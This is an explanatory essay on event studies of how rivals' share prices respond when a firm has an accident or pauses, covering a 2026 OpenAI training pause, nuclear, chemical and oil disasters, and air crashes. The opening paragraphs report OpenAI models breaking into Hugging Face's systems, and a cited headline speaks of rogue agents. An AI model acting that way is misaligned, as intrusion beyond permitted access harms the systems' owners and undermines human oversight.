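# Whether Rivals Gain or Suffer When an AI Lab Pauses After a Safety Incident

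## How share prices show who gains from another firm's accident

In August 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, stopped part of the training of its newest AI models for two weeks, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. OpenAI gave two reasons in its announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, and there was early evidence that a coming model called Astra might have a critical level of hacking ability.

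When a firm has an accident and slows down, its competitors may gain the customers, staff and time it loses. But customers and governments may instead take the accident as a warning about the whole industry, in which case the competitors suffer too. Economists have mostly used share prices to tell which happened, because investors lose money when they guess wrong and listed firms have a price for every trading day.

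Researchers use event studies, which measure how far share prices moved on a piece of news beyond what the general market explains. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, explains that if investors are rational, prices reflect the effect of an event at once, so a researcher can look at a few days of prices instead of waiting years to see the effect on profits. The method is very common. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu (2025), in *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies*, counted 305 articles that refer to it in just two finance journals between 2010 and 2025.

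### From a share price to an abnormal return

The researcher starts by identifying the first day on which investors could have known the news. That day can be hard to identify. WorldCom, an American telephone company, filed for bankruptcy on 21 July 2002, but Jorion and Zhang (2006), in *Good and Bad Credit Contagion*, show that investors had seen trouble coming for months. The yearly cost of insuring WorldCom's debt against default rose from 1.2% of the sum insured in January 2001 to 20.5% by 29 April 2002. A study dated to the filing would have missed most of the bad news. OpenAI's pause presents a milder version of the problem, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, reported on 7 August, eleven days before the announcement, that the company was slowing work on Astra.

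The researcher measures returns over an event window, a set number of days around the event date, commonly three. A wider window captures more of the response to news that leaked early or that investors were slow to react to, but it also includes more unrelated price movements.

Next comes a forecast of what the share would have done had nothing happened. The usual forecast is the market model, a straight line fitted to older data that relates the share's daily return to the market's. Jindal and Slotegraaf (2023), in *Effects of advertising and R&D on spillovers from a rival's bankruptcy*, fitted theirs on the period from 250 to 50 trading days before each announcement; stopping well short of the date helps keep early rumours out of the estimate. The fit gives two numbers. One, *a*, is the share's average drift on a day when the market stands still. The other, *b*, is how strongly the share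 responds when the market moves. The abnormal return is what remains after subtracting the forecast from R, the share's actual return:

abnormal return = R − (a + b × market return)

Adding up the abnormal returns over the event window gives the cumulative abnormal return, or CAR.

In an invented example, a rival's share has *a* = 0 and *b* = 1.2. On the day another firm reports an accident, the market falls 0.5% and the rival's share falls 3.4%. The model predicts a fall of 1.2 × 0.5% = 0.6%, so the abnormal return is −3.4% + 0.6% = −2.8%.

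A move of −2.8% could easily be chance. Suppose the part of this share's daily movement that the market doesn't explain has a standard deviation of about 2%. Then −2.8% is only 1.4 standard deviations from zero, and if the unexplained movements follow a bell curve, the share moves at least that much, up or down, on about one day in six. A single firm's return on a single day is therefore weak evidence. Widening the window doesn't make this result stronger, because the noise accumulates. Over three days the standard deviation is about 3.5%, so a total of −2.8% would be even less remarkable.

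Studying more accidents reduces the noise. With 25 accidents on different dates, one rival for each, and the same average of −2.8%, the noise in that average would shrink to 2% divided by the square root of 25, or 0.4%. The average would then be seven standard deviations from zero. This is why Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu regard the estimate for a single firm as a case study and the average over many firms as the quantity worth estimating.

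Real effects are often much smaller than the invented one. Jindal and Slotegraaf studied 542 bankruptcies of large American companies between 1980 and 2017. On the day of the news, firms in the same industry lost 0.21% on average, while the spread between individual firms was about 6%. With 4,923 observations, the average loss was just distinguishable from chance (a t-statistic of −2.19, where about 2 is the customary threshold). They found no significant effect on the two days before or after.

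### Contagion and competition

The terms for the two ways a firm's misfortune can affect its rivals come from research on bankruptcy. The contagion effect is the loss rivals suffer because the news lowers trust in the whole industry or leads to new regulation. The competitive effect is the gain rivals make because they take customers, staff or lead time from the troubled firm.

*Contagion and Competitive Intraindustry Effects of Bankruptcy Announcements* (Lang and Stulz, 1992) measured the net effect of contagion and competitive gains on the share prices of bankrupt companies' competitors. It covered 59 filings between 1970 and 1989 under Chapter 11, the American procedure in which a company keeps operating while it reorganises its debts. For each filing, Lang and Stulz tracked a portfolio of the bankrupt company's competitors, weighted by market value. The competitors lost about 1% on average,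 so contagion outweighed competitors' gains. The loss was larger in industries with a lot of debt and in those where competitors' shares had tended to move together with the bankrupt company's.

In highly concentrated industries with little debt, competitors' shares rose about 2.2% instead of falling, according to EventStudyTools' *Competitive Dynamics*, a guide to this research that takes the figure from the original study. Concentration matters because the customers of a troubled firm have only two alternatives in a three-firm market, so each rival can gain far more of them than it would in a market of a hundred firms. Debt matters because shareholders are paid only after lenders. If a company's business is worth 100 and it owes 80, the shareholders own 20, so bad news that lowers the value of the business by 1% lowers the value of the shares by 5%.

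Later work mostly agrees that competitors lose value on average when a firm goes bankrupt. Ferris, Jayaraman and Makhija repeated the exercise in 1997. According to EventStudyTools, they found that competitors lost 0.56% over three days when weighted by size, but only 0.12% when weighted equally. Small percentage losses can add up across an industry, and in total the competitors lost $3.32 for every dollar that the bankrupt firm's shareholders lost. Lenders seem to react in the same way. *Industry contagion in loan spreads* reports that companies pay more for loans in the two years surrounding a rival's bankruptcy, and that the increase is smaller in concentrated industries.

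Cheng and McDonald, in *Industry structure and ripple effects of bankruptcy announcements*, found that surviving airlines gained when another airline went bankrupt, while surviving railroads lost when another railroad did. They attribute the difference to market structure. But rivals can gain or lose even within one industry. Jindal and Slotegraaf note that when United Airlines filed for bankruptcy, shares in American, Continental and Delta fell by 6% to 7%.

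All these figures show only the net of the two effects, which can happen together. If lost trust lowers a rival's share price by 3% and new customers raise it by 3%, the abnormal return is zero, the same as if investors had not reacted. A positive return means that the competitive effect was larger, but there may still have been contagion.

Jorion and Zhang partly separated the two effects by comparing different kinds of bad news. A company that files under Chapter 11 may come back with lower debts and wages, which does not help its rivals, while one that files under Chapter 7 closes for good, and rivals can win its customers. They also looked at sudden jumps in the cost of insuring a company's debt, which surprise investors but usually happen without the company going out of business.

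| News about one company | Cases | Rivals' average abnormal return over three days |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter 11 (reorganises) | 272 | −0.08% |
| Chapter 7 (closes) | 22 | +0.44% |
| Sudden jump in the cost of insuring its debt | 170 | −0.56% |

As one would expect, rivals gained when the company left the market and lost when it stayed. I would not rely on the exact numbers, because the share-price results were barely significant and ten of the 22 closures came from one industry, computer storage. The direction has better support, because the cost of insuring the rivals' own debt, a less noisy measure, fit the same pattern in all three cases. A firm that stops work for a few weeks after an accident has not left the market, so on this evidence its rivals should expect less of a windfall than from a closure.

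### The accident, the firm's own stop and the order to stop

Unlike a bankruptcy, which is a single piece of news, an accident followed by a pause is at least two, and they may move rivals' share prices in opposite directions. The incident effect is the price change caused by news of the accident, and the pause effect is the further change caused by news that the firm is stopping or slowing.

Investors can learn from the accident about a technology that rivals may also use. The pause should help rivals by temporarily removing a competitor, but investors may also learn something from the pause itself. *Competitors Stock Price Reaction to Mass Layoff Announcements*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, describes the same ambiguity for layoffs. If a firm cuts jobs because demand is falling everywhere, the announcement is bad news for its competitors too, but if the firm's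 own position has changed, the announcement shifts wealth from some firms to others. Similarly, investors will bid up rivals' shares if they conclude that the paused firm found a danger peculiar to its own product, but they may bid them down if they think every firm in the industry has the same danger and only one has admitted it.

Rivals can still take business from the firm that had the accident if a government orders only that firm to stop. But an order that covers every firm leaves none running to take that business, so rivals mostly just bear the cost of the stop.

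Separating these effects requires measuring share prices on the date of each event. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that rivals' shares fall 3% on Monday when the accident becomes public and rise 1% on Thursday when the firm announces a pause. A study that treats the week as one event will report −2% and call it contagion, which is correct for the week as a whole but hides the rivals' gain from the pause.

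The more investors expect a pause, the less rivals' share prices move when it is announced, so its effect is hard to measure even when the accident and the announcement fall on different days. Suppose a pause would raise rivals' share prices by 2%, and after an accident on Monday investors see a 70% chance of one. Then 1.4 points of that gain enter prices on Monday, mixed with the damage from the accident, and only 0.6 points remain for Thursday, when the pause is announced. Measuring each event by that day's price change therefore understates both the accident's harm to rivals and their gain from the pause.

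Comparing share prices around more than one event can help show why rivals gain. As EventStudyTools describes it, Eckbo (1983) tested whether rivals gain from mergers because the merged firm will collude with them to raise prices. Rivals' shares rose by about 2.45% around the merger proposals. If collusion had been the reason, the shares should have fallen back when the authorities filed a complaint against the merger. They didn't, so Eckbo rejected that explanation, which the initial rise alone could not have ruled out.

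News coverage seldom separates an accident from the responses to it. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms and Bernie Sanders threatens Senate action* (2026) puts the accident, the firm's own slowdown and the threat of government action in one headline, and investors reading it would have reacted to all three at once.

### Where the measurement goes wrong

Other news on the same day can also move share prices. Jindal and Slotegraaf therefore excluded any firm that had its own news, such as an earnings report, a new product or an acquisition, within a three-day window around the bankruptcy. Their sample of thousands was large enough to allow this, and their results held when they put those firms back in. A researcher with only one event can't exclude it. Liu (2026), in *急踩刹车，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a Chinese business-news report, noted that on the day of OpenAI's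 announcement the press also reported that investors were disappointed with the company's revenue growth. If a rival's share price rose that day, either piece of news could have been the reason.

Another problem affects every study of a single famous accident. All the rivals are measured on the same date, and their shares tend to move together, so ten rivals do not provide ten independent pieces of evidence. Suppose each has the usual unexplained movement of 2% a day, and the average of the ten falls 1.5%. If the ten were independent, the noise in their average would be about 0.6%, and the fall would look solid at 2.4 standard deviations. If the unexplained movements of any two of them have a correlation of 0.3, which is modest for firms in one industry, the noise is about 1.2% and the fall is only 1.2 standard deviations, too small to count as a finding. Jindal and Slotegraaf warn that the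 most widely used tests assume independence and so overstate how sure one can be. They used an older test that avoids this by measuring how much the average of the whole group normally varies from day to day.

Forecast errors grow when markets are turbulent, because the forecast depends on *b* and nobody knows *b* exactly. If the true value is 1.5 and the researcher uses 1.2, then on a day when the market falls 0.5% the error is 0.15 percentage points, which hardly matters. On a day when the market falls 6%, the error is 1.8 points, easily large enough to be mistaken for an effect. One study found that, during the 2008 financial crisis, firms with connections to the incoming Treasury Secretary gained a good deal when news of the appointment came out. When Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu replaced the market model with a synthetic control, a weighted basket of other shares that had previously tracked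 the firms' shares, the effect disappeared.

Small errors also add up over time. A forecast that is off by 0.05% a day is off by 0.15% after three days and by 6% after 120. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu conclude that the ordinary method remains reliable over short windows when the timing of events is close to random, but that results over months or years deserve suspicion. This is a problem for studying pauses, because a lost lead may take many months to show. The method can still capture what investors expected at the time.

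The market model also assumes that the news doesn't affect the index, which is reasonable when the firms involved are small. But very large AI firms are a big part of the index against which researchers measure them. If AI-related companies make up 30% of an index, and an accident takes 3% off all their share prices while other shares stay unchanged, the index falls 0.9%. With *b* at 1.2, the model then predicts a 1.08% fall in each AI share, so the estimated abnormal return is −1.92% instead of −3%, which understates the contagion by more than a third.

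Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026), in *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions*, show that using an industry index can also exaggerate a firm's loss. In July 2020 the chipmaker Intel disclosed long delays to its next generation of chips. Its shares fell sharply, and those of its competitor AMD rose. AMD's rise would have lifted an industry index that included it, so a model using that index would predict too high a return for Intel that day and overstate its loss. The three authors think the problem is worse with AI because the news affects a wider range of companies. When the AI company Anthropic released a tool for legal work in February 2026, shares in the publishers Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer fell.

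The proposed remedies are sensible: taking the affected firms out of the index, trying several indices, or looking at prices minute by minute. But each requires someone to decide which firms the news affected before measuring whether it affected them.

Published average effects may also be too large, because journals publish striking results more readily than null ones. Research on cyber incidents includes an attempt to adjust for this bias.

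### What prices leave out

Even a perfect event study would measure only what shareholders expect to earn. Becker and Strömberg, writing about company law, point out that decisions that raise the value of a firm's shares may harm its creditors, its employees or the environment, and that shareholders don't bear that harm.

After an accident, changes in share prices can differ widely from changes in public safety. A rule that makes every plant in an industry safer, and saves lives, may well push down all the firms' shares, because they pay for the equipment while other people get most of the benefit. In an event study, that fall would appear as contagion. If a rival skips its own safety checks to exploit a competitor's pause, its shares may rise, and that would appear as a competitive gain. Both results would be correct about profit, but a regulator couldn't use them to judge whether the public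 had become safer.

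## Nuclear, chemical and oil disasters

A nuclear accident, chemical leak or oil spill seldom removes a company from its market, so its rivals have few customers to win. The rivals also tend to run similar equipment under the same regulator. Both conditions make contagion more likely to dominate, and it did after five of the six disasters below, at least among the firms most like the one that had the accident. The exception was the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, when petrol prices rose and other oil companies gained.

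### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, failed. Companies then cancelled several planned reactors, safety rules became stricter, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took longer to certify finished plants, according to *Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island* (Bowen, Castanias and Daley, 1983).

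They studied the daily share returns of American electricity companies. Ferstl, Utz and Wimmer (2012) summarise the results in *The Effect of the Japan 2011 Disaster on Nuclear and Alternative Energy*. The shares fell by more than the market explained, and shares in companies with large nuclear commitments fell further than shares in those with none. Hill and Schneeweis, also in 1983, found much the same in monthly returns. Utilities with nuclear plants lost value in the month of the accident and again in the next, while the other utilities' losses were not statistically significant.

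American utilities at the time were mostly regional monopolies, so households generally couldn't switch from a nuclear utility to a coal-burning one. Rivals therefore had hardly any business to gain, and the measured loss is close to pure contagion. It may understate the harm, because regulators set the utilities' prices and could let them recover new safety costs from customers. Bowen and colleagues pointed out that share prices might not have moved at all if investors had expected utilities to recover those costs in full.

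On 15 March, two weeks before the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered five working plants to shut while it re-examined their safety standards, according to *Investigation into the risk perceptions of investors in the securities of nuclear-dependent electric utilities*. The March return therefore reflects both the shutdown order and the accident, and only daily prices can separate their effects.

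Investors also distinguished between nuclear utilities. *A Comparison of the Effects of the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island Nuclear Accidents* reports larger losses for companies that were already in trouble with the regulator and for those with reactors near big cities. That would make sense if investors were considering where the next accident would do most damage, or which plants the regulator would look at first. Barrett, Heuson and Kolb (1986), whose work Ferstl and colleagues also summarise, found that the extra interest investors demanded on utility bonds rose across the industry, and most for companies with nuclear plants.

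Researchers disagree about whether the accident also made utilities permanently riskier to own. Bowen and colleagues found a lasting rise in the shares' sensitivity to the market (*b*). Investors demand a higher return on shares with a higher *b*, which makes new plants more expensive to finance. *The Impact of "Three Mile Island" Upon Electric Utilities' Cost of Capital* found no significant change in *b*, which is a share's correlation with the market multiplied by its own volatility and divided by the market's volatility. According to the paper, nuclear utilities' returns became more volatile but also moved less closely with the market, and the two changes cancelled out. On this reading, the accident was a shock specific to nuclear utilities, which investors with diversified holdings could mostly ignore.

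The explosion at Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union, in April 1986 also hurt American utilities, which had different reactor designs and a different government. Fields and Janjigian (1989) found abnormal losses over 20 days for American utilities in general, with larger ones for nuclear companies. But Kalra, Henderson and Raines (1993), who studied the same accident, found the worst losses among companies with only 10% to 20% of their capacity in nuclear power, which is hard to explain if exposure to nuclear power was all that mattered.

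### Fukushima and the German closures

The Fukushima disaster comes closer to an experiment, because governments responded very differently to the same accident. On Friday 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off the cooling at the Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO) Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. A hydrogen explosion followed on Saturday. On Monday, the German government announced that it would immediately shut almost half of the country's reactors for safety checks and suspend its plan to extend the lives of the rest. Only three months earlier, it had extended those lives by an average of 12 years.

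Ferstl and colleagues studied every listed company with at least 1,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity in four countries, except one German company whose shares hardly traded. The sample had nine companies in Japan, two in Germany, one in France and 17 in the United States. The event window was the five trading days from 14 to 18 March. The Japanese companies lost 9.9% on average, but TEPCO accounted for most of that. Its eight Japanese rivals lost 3.0% on average, which was still statistically significant. These averages imply that TEPCO lost about 65%.

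Those eight rivals provide less evidence than eight independent companies would. The unexplained movements of the nine Japanese shares had an average correlation of 0.72, so the average of all nine is about as noisy as the average of 1.3 independent shares. Ferstl and colleagues allowed for this correlation in their tests. Over the next four weeks the rivals lost another 8.9%, but that loss could have been due to chance.

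Rivals also faced a more direct cost. On 13 April investors learned that the government might cap TEPCO's liability and make other nuclear companies help pay the compensation, with contributions of about $50 billion in total. Every Japanese nuclear share except TEPCO's had a significant negative return that day. Ferstl and colleagues excluded the day from their averages as unrelated news, which is defensible for measuring the first reaction, but the proposed payments were a consequence of the accident.

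*How Policy Changes Affect Shareholder Wealth* (Betzer, Doumet and Rinne, 2011) compared Germany's three listed nuclear companies (E.ON, RWE and EnBW) with 35 renewable-energy firms. On Monday 14 March, the nuclear companies lost 3.3% and the renewable firms gained about 11%. Over 20 trading days, the nuclear companies lost 3.5% and the renewable firms gained 17.9%.

The renewable firms were also rivals, because they sold a substitute, and they gained from the closures. The gains and losses were similar in euros because the nuclear companies were worth about ten times as much. Their small percentage loss came to €2.1 billion over the 20 days, against a gain of €1.9 billion for renewables. Betzer and colleagues did not subtract the general movement of the market from these changes in total market value, so the figures are only a rough guide to how much value the closures moved from nuclear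 to renewable firms. The renewable average also includes some very large price movements by small companies. Ferstl and colleagues estimated that the solar company Conergy had an abnormal return of 109% on the Tuesday alone.

Betzer and colleagues attribute the German movements to the policy, not the accident. The timing only partly supports this. German shares traded on the Friday after the earthquake, and the nuclear companies rose by about 1%. But the government made its announcement at 4:05 on Monday afternoon, late in the trading day, so Monday's return also reflects a weekend of news about the explosion and possible meltdowns.

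Comparing countries helps more, since investors everywhere received the same news about the accident.

| Country | Government response in March 2011 | Nuclear companies, 5 days (Ferstl and colleagues) | Nuclear and conventional power companies, 20 days (Betzer and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | No immediate change of policy | −9.9% (−3.0% without TEPCO) | |
| Germany | Shut almost half its reactors | −6.4% | −3.5% |
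| Switzerland | Stopped plans for three new reactors | | −16.0% |
| France | Kept its policy | −6.3% | −5.6% |
| Italy | Had no reactors; suspended plans to build | | −0.9% |
| Austria | Had no reactors | | +15.7% |
| United States | Kept its policy; began a safety review | −3.2% (not significant) | −1.5% (not significant) |

The Austrian case supports the policy explanation. Austria's power companies had no reactors to lose and expected to sell at higher prices once Germany produced less. Switzerland also fits, since its government acted against nuclear power too. France does not fit, because French companies' shares fell even though the companies should have gained from President Sarkozy's later offer to sell Germany the electricity it would lack. Investors may have feared that France would tighten its own rules, although nobody had announced such a policy. The American figures suggest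 that where investors were confident the government would not act, the accident alone did little measurable harm to nuclear companies.

### Two oil spills with opposite results

On 24 March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska. Patten and Nance (1998), in *Regulatory cost effects in a good news environment*, found that 25 other oil companies had significantly positive cumulative abnormal returns over the next 15 trading days. Wholesale and retail petrol prices in the United States had risen sharply right after the accident, and the other companies could sell their petrol at the higher prices.

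Patten and Nance found that the companies that gained least were the larger ones, those whose financial reports discussed operations in Alaska, and those that had previously disclosed little about their environmental record. These companies had the most to fear from new rules or public anger. Higher fuel prices apparently lifted the whole industry while the threat of regulation held some companies back, so the average return alone does not rule out contagion.

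On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that BP was leasing in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded and killed 11 people. Oil flowed from the well until July. In *The BP Oil Spill*, Heflin and Wallace (2017) found losses among other companies drilling in American waters.

In their earlier working paper, Heflin and Wallace found that the average return across 162 oil and gas companies other than BP was −0.7% over the eight trading days from 21 to 30 April, which was indistinguishable from zero. But the 29 companies that drilled offshore in American waters lost 5.7%. To check whether this was ordinary volatility in oil shares, Heflin and Wallace ran the same calculation on 39 other eight-day periods from October 2008 to December 2009. None produced as strong a negative result for the offshore group.

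Rivals gained in 1989 but lost, or at best broke even, in 2010, and Heflin and Wallace point to supply as the reason. The BP well would have produced about 40,000 barrels a day, roughly 0.2% of the 18.7 million the United States was using, so losing it had no discernible effect on prices. A boycott didn't help competitors much either. Some drivers avoided BP's filling stations, but BP owned very few of them, and the fuel at any station may come from several producers. Because rivals gained so little business, investors were left with the prospect of more regulation or another spill.

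Oil and gas companies seem to have seen the spill as a threat mainly to offshore drillers. In their next annual reports, 23 of 27 offshore drillers mentioned it, but only 19 of 130 other oil and gas companies did.

It is less certain how long the loss lasted. Over 71 trading days, to the end of July, the offshore companies' average abnormal return was −0.9%, but this estimate is too noisy to establish a recovery. It is compatible with anything from a loss of about 12% to a gain of about 11%. PLOS's *Largest marine oil spill in history didn't harm BP's long-term stock market returns* (2022), a news release on research by McGuire and colleagues, reports no lasting damage to other oil companies' returns or reputations. BP's reputation declined through 2017, though the spill did not significantly harm its share returns in the longer run.

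### The drilling moratorium

The American government imposed a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling four weeks after Heflin and Wallace's eight-day window closed. IADC's *Moratorium, Jobs, and Oil Revenue*, an archived page from the official inquiry into the spill, records that the order covered drilling in more than 500 feet of water and halted work on 33 rigs in the Gulf. Most of the companies it stopped had nothing to do with the accident. The order stopped every deepwater driller in the Gulf, so none could take work from the others.

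Hunsader, Javine and Dickens (2012), in *The Oil Industry's Stock Price Responses to Events Surrounding the Deepwater Horizon Explosion*, tested how share prices in six branches of the oil industry reacted to the explosion and, separately, to the moratorium. They found almost no reaction to the explosion, apart from a small and barely significant gain for drilling companies. However, they counted only 20 and 21 April. The rig exploded at about ten in the evening on the 20th, after American share trading had ended, so their window covers one trading day before the accident and one after it. Investors still knew very little on the 21st, and the Coast Guard did not confirm that the well was leaking until the 24th. This short window may explain why the result appears to contradict Heflin and Wallace.

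The moratorium had a clearer effect. Around its announcement on 28 May, abnormal returns were −2.1% for drilling companies with no part in the accident and −3.3% for makers of drilling machinery. Hunsader and colleagues call these cumulative returns, but their regression fits a single daily coefficient to each three-day window, which suggests that the full three-day losses were nearer 6% and 10%. Among drillers, only companies with operations in the Gulf had significant losses. *Share market reaction to the BP oil spill and the US government moratorium on exploration* (Sabet, Cam and Heaney, 2012) also found harm to a range of companies well beyond BP and its subcontractors, and considered the moratorium perhaps the most damaging response to the disaster.

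The moratorium may not explain the whole loss, for two reasons. First, BP's attempt to plug the well with heavy mud, the "top kill", failed over the weekend after the announcement. The last day of the event window was the first trading day after that failure, so the window also includes the news that oil would keep flowing for weeks or months. Second, the drillers' shares did not recover when a judge lifted the moratorium in June. If the ban had caused the fall, one would expect at least some rebound. Hunsader and colleagues suggest that investors expected the government to appeal. It did, and it issued a second moratorium on 12 July. Machinery makers fell again on that news, but drillers did not.

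Nobody clearly gained. Drillers without operations in the Gulf might have picked up work, but showed no significant movement. In Germany, by contrast, closing reactors left a visible gap in the electricity supply for renewable firms and Austrian power stations to fill.

The moratorium did less economic damage than many had predicted. In September the federal government estimated that it might temporarily eliminate 8,000 to 12,000 jobs on the Gulf Coast. Hunsader and colleagues report that unemployment claims were lower than expected and that only two of the affected deepwater rigs left the Gulf. Many companies used the time to service and upgrade their equipment, or moved some of their operations onshore.

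The moratorium officially ended on 12 October 2010, but the government issued no deepwater permit until 28 February 2011. Two weeks before the moratorium ended, the government had introduced new rules on well design, blowout preventers and worker training, which some companies called a moratorium in all but name. Seahawk Drilling filed for bankruptcy in February 2011 and blamed the slow permits. For a firm estimating what a rival's accident might cost it, the announced length of a forced stop may be a poor guide to its actual length.

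### Bhopal and the value of disclosure

In December 1984, gas leaked from a plant of the American chemical company Union Carbide in Bhopal, India, killing about 4,000 people and injuring 200,000. Blacconiere and Patten (1994), in *Environmental Disclosures, Regulatory Costs, and Changes in Firm Value*, found that other chemical companies' shares fell significantly. Proposals for stricter regulation of the industry followed in the United States.

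Companies that had written more about environmental matters in their last financial report before the leak lost less. They may have been better prepared. A company that has already counted its environmental liabilities and paid for pollution controls has less to fear from a new law, and investors can learn this from its report. But a company with a poor record may also write at length about the environment to look responsible. Patten found evidence of this in a 2002 study, in which companies that released more toxic chemicals had more extensive disclosures.

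Heflin and Wallace considered the evidence from Bhopal weak and tested the idea again on the BP spill. They scored each company on how many of seven items it disclosed, such as a disaster recovery plan, environmental spending and environmental lawsuits. Among the 29 offshore drillers, those scoring above the median for the full sample of 162 companies lost about 1.5% over the eight days, while the others lost about 8.2%. This large difference comes from very few companies, and bigger companies tend to disclose more. In one version of the test that controlled for size, the benefit of an extra item fell by about half, to 1.1 percentage points, and was no longer statistically significant.

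Heflin and Wallace found that after the spill, companies with poorer environmental records were more likely to add material about their disaster plans, as one would expect if they were trying to reassure people. Yet those companies' environmental performance then improved, so the new material had some substance.

Disclosure could therefore protect a company from contagion either by showing investors that it is safer or by misleading them. Researchers can't tell which happened from share prices over a few days, because those prices reflect only what investors believed at the time.

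### How shared losses led industries to police themselves

If one company's accident lowers the value of all the others, each has a reason to care how the rest run their plants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety measure costs a company $10 million, saves it $6 million in expected accident losses, and saves each of its 49 competitors $0.5 million in expected contagion. The company won't buy the measure on its own, because it would lose $4 million. But the industry would save $30.5 million for the $10 million spent, so all 50 companies could be better off if they agreed to require it of one another.

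Within months of Three Mile Island, American nuclear utilities concluded that an accident at one badly run plant could close even the best-run plants. In 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams of experts, many on loan from other utilities, to inspect every plant. Rees (1994) tells INPO's history in *Hostages of Each Other*.

INPO kept its reports confidential, but it gathered utility heads together and told them how their plants compared. An executive whose plant was rated badly had to face colleagues who knew that their own companies were at risk. The utilities' joint insurer also took INPO's assessments into account, which gave the utilities a financial reason to cooperate.

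Rees uses the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to show the limits of peer pressure. INPO criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut. INPO took its complaints to the company's board only after that order, and the top executives left. Rees concludes that INPO's influence depended on a government regulator that could close a plant.

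American plants became more reliable. In *Learning by accident?*, David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996) studied the fall in the risk of unplanned outages after Three Mile Island. Fewer unexpected shutdowns suggest better maintenance and operation. However, the government was also tightening its rules in those years, so the improvement can't all be credited to INPO.

The chemical industry responded to Bhopal with Responsible Care, a programme that began in Canada in 1985. The main American trade association adopted it in 1988. Members promised to follow codes of practice on matters such as plant safety, pollution and dealing with neighbouring communities. Unlike the nuclear utilities, they did not at first have to admit outside inspectors, and the association had no real penalties for members that broke their promises.

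Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, tested whether the Responsible Care programme reduced spillovers. They treated the industry's reputation as a shared resource that any one company can damage for all. They measured how chemical companies' share prices responded to accidents at other chemical companies before and after the programme began. Accidents harmed other companies, but less so afterwards. This comparison can't fully separate the programme's effect from that of other changes over the same period. In 1986, for instance, Congress required plants to report their toxic releases to the public, which would also have helped investors judge companies individually.

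Smaller spillovers do not necessarily mean fewer accidents. Companies with bad records have the most to gain from joining a programme that signals good conduct, and if nobody checks, they can join without improving. King and Lenox had already found signs of this in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), where members of Responsible Care reduced their toxic emissions more slowly than non-members did. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that members' plants released about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside the programme.

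The same two researchers reached a more favourable result for accidents than for routine pollution. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) estimated that Responsible Care cut the likelihood of accidents at members' plants by more than two-thirds. One plausible reason is that an explosion at a chemical plant makes the news and costs the whole industry money, while slightly higher emissions usually do neither. If so, companies policed each other most effectively where one company's failure could hurt the others, and people living near the plants could not count on the same protection from harm that did not affect share prices.

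## Air crashes and grounded aircraft

Travellers who lose faith in one airline can switch to another, whereas most American households in 1979 could not switch away from a nuclear utility. After a crash, rival airlines may therefore gain customers, though they may also lose some if people become afraid to fly at all. Because airlines compete on some routes and not on others, economists have been able to look for both effects in the same crashes.

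### The airline that crashed

Chance and Ferris (1987) studied 49 crashes involving airlines listed on the two main American stock exchanges. According to Havelaar, who summarises their work in a student thesis, the airline's stock lost 1.2% on average on the day of the crash, and the worst single loss was 11.4%. The losses were larger when more people died. Chance and Ferris found no significant stock movement on the following days and no significant effect on the rest of the industry.

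As with the bankruptcies, an average near zero may hide two effects that cancel out, in this case passengers switching airlines and passengers becoming afraid to fly.

### Sorting rivals by shared routes

Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998), in *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, separated the effect of passengers switching airlines from the effect of a general fear of flying by comparing rivals. Passengers who avoid the crashed airline can only switch to one that flies where they want to go, so direct competitors should gain from switching. General fear of flying should also hurt airlines that share no routes with the crashed one.

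They measured how far each rival's markets overlapped with those of the crashed airline, and then fitted a straight line to the rivals' abnormal returns:

rival's abnormal return = *c* + *s* × overlap

The constant *c* is the predicted return for a rival with no overlap. Such a rival can't pick up the crashed airline's passengers, so a negative *c* indicates contagion. The slope *s* is how much the predicted return rises as overlap increases, and a positive *s* indicates switching.

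As an invented example, suppose overlap runs from 0 to 1, *c* is −1% and *s* is 3%. A rival with no overlap loses 1%, while one with an overlap of 0.8 gains 1.4%, which is the 2.4% it gains from switching minus the 1% it loses to fear. If the average overlap is one third, the average return is zero, and a researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that the crash had no effect on rivals.

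Bosch and colleagues found evidence that after a crash some passengers switch to rival airlines, but also that the crash reduces demand for flying in general, which hurts rivals. These effects could offset each other, so the results are compatible with Chance and Ferris's finding of no average effect on the industry.

The slope is more trustworthy than the constant because it compares airlines on the same day. A jump in the oil price that hits all airlines equally would lower the constant and be mistaken for fear of flying, but it wouldn't change the slope. However, the method assumes that fear hurts all rivals equally. If people along the crashed airline's routes hear more about the crash and become more afraid, the high-overlap rivals suffer more contagion than the others, and the slope understates how many passengers switched.

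### When fear outweighs switching

The number of deaths seems to affect which force is stronger. Ho, Qiu and Tang (2013), in *Do airlines always suffer from crashes?*, found that rival airlines' shares fell after large disasters but rose after crashes with few deaths. They attribute the falls to longer news coverage of large disasters, which frightens people who would never have flown with the airline that crashed.

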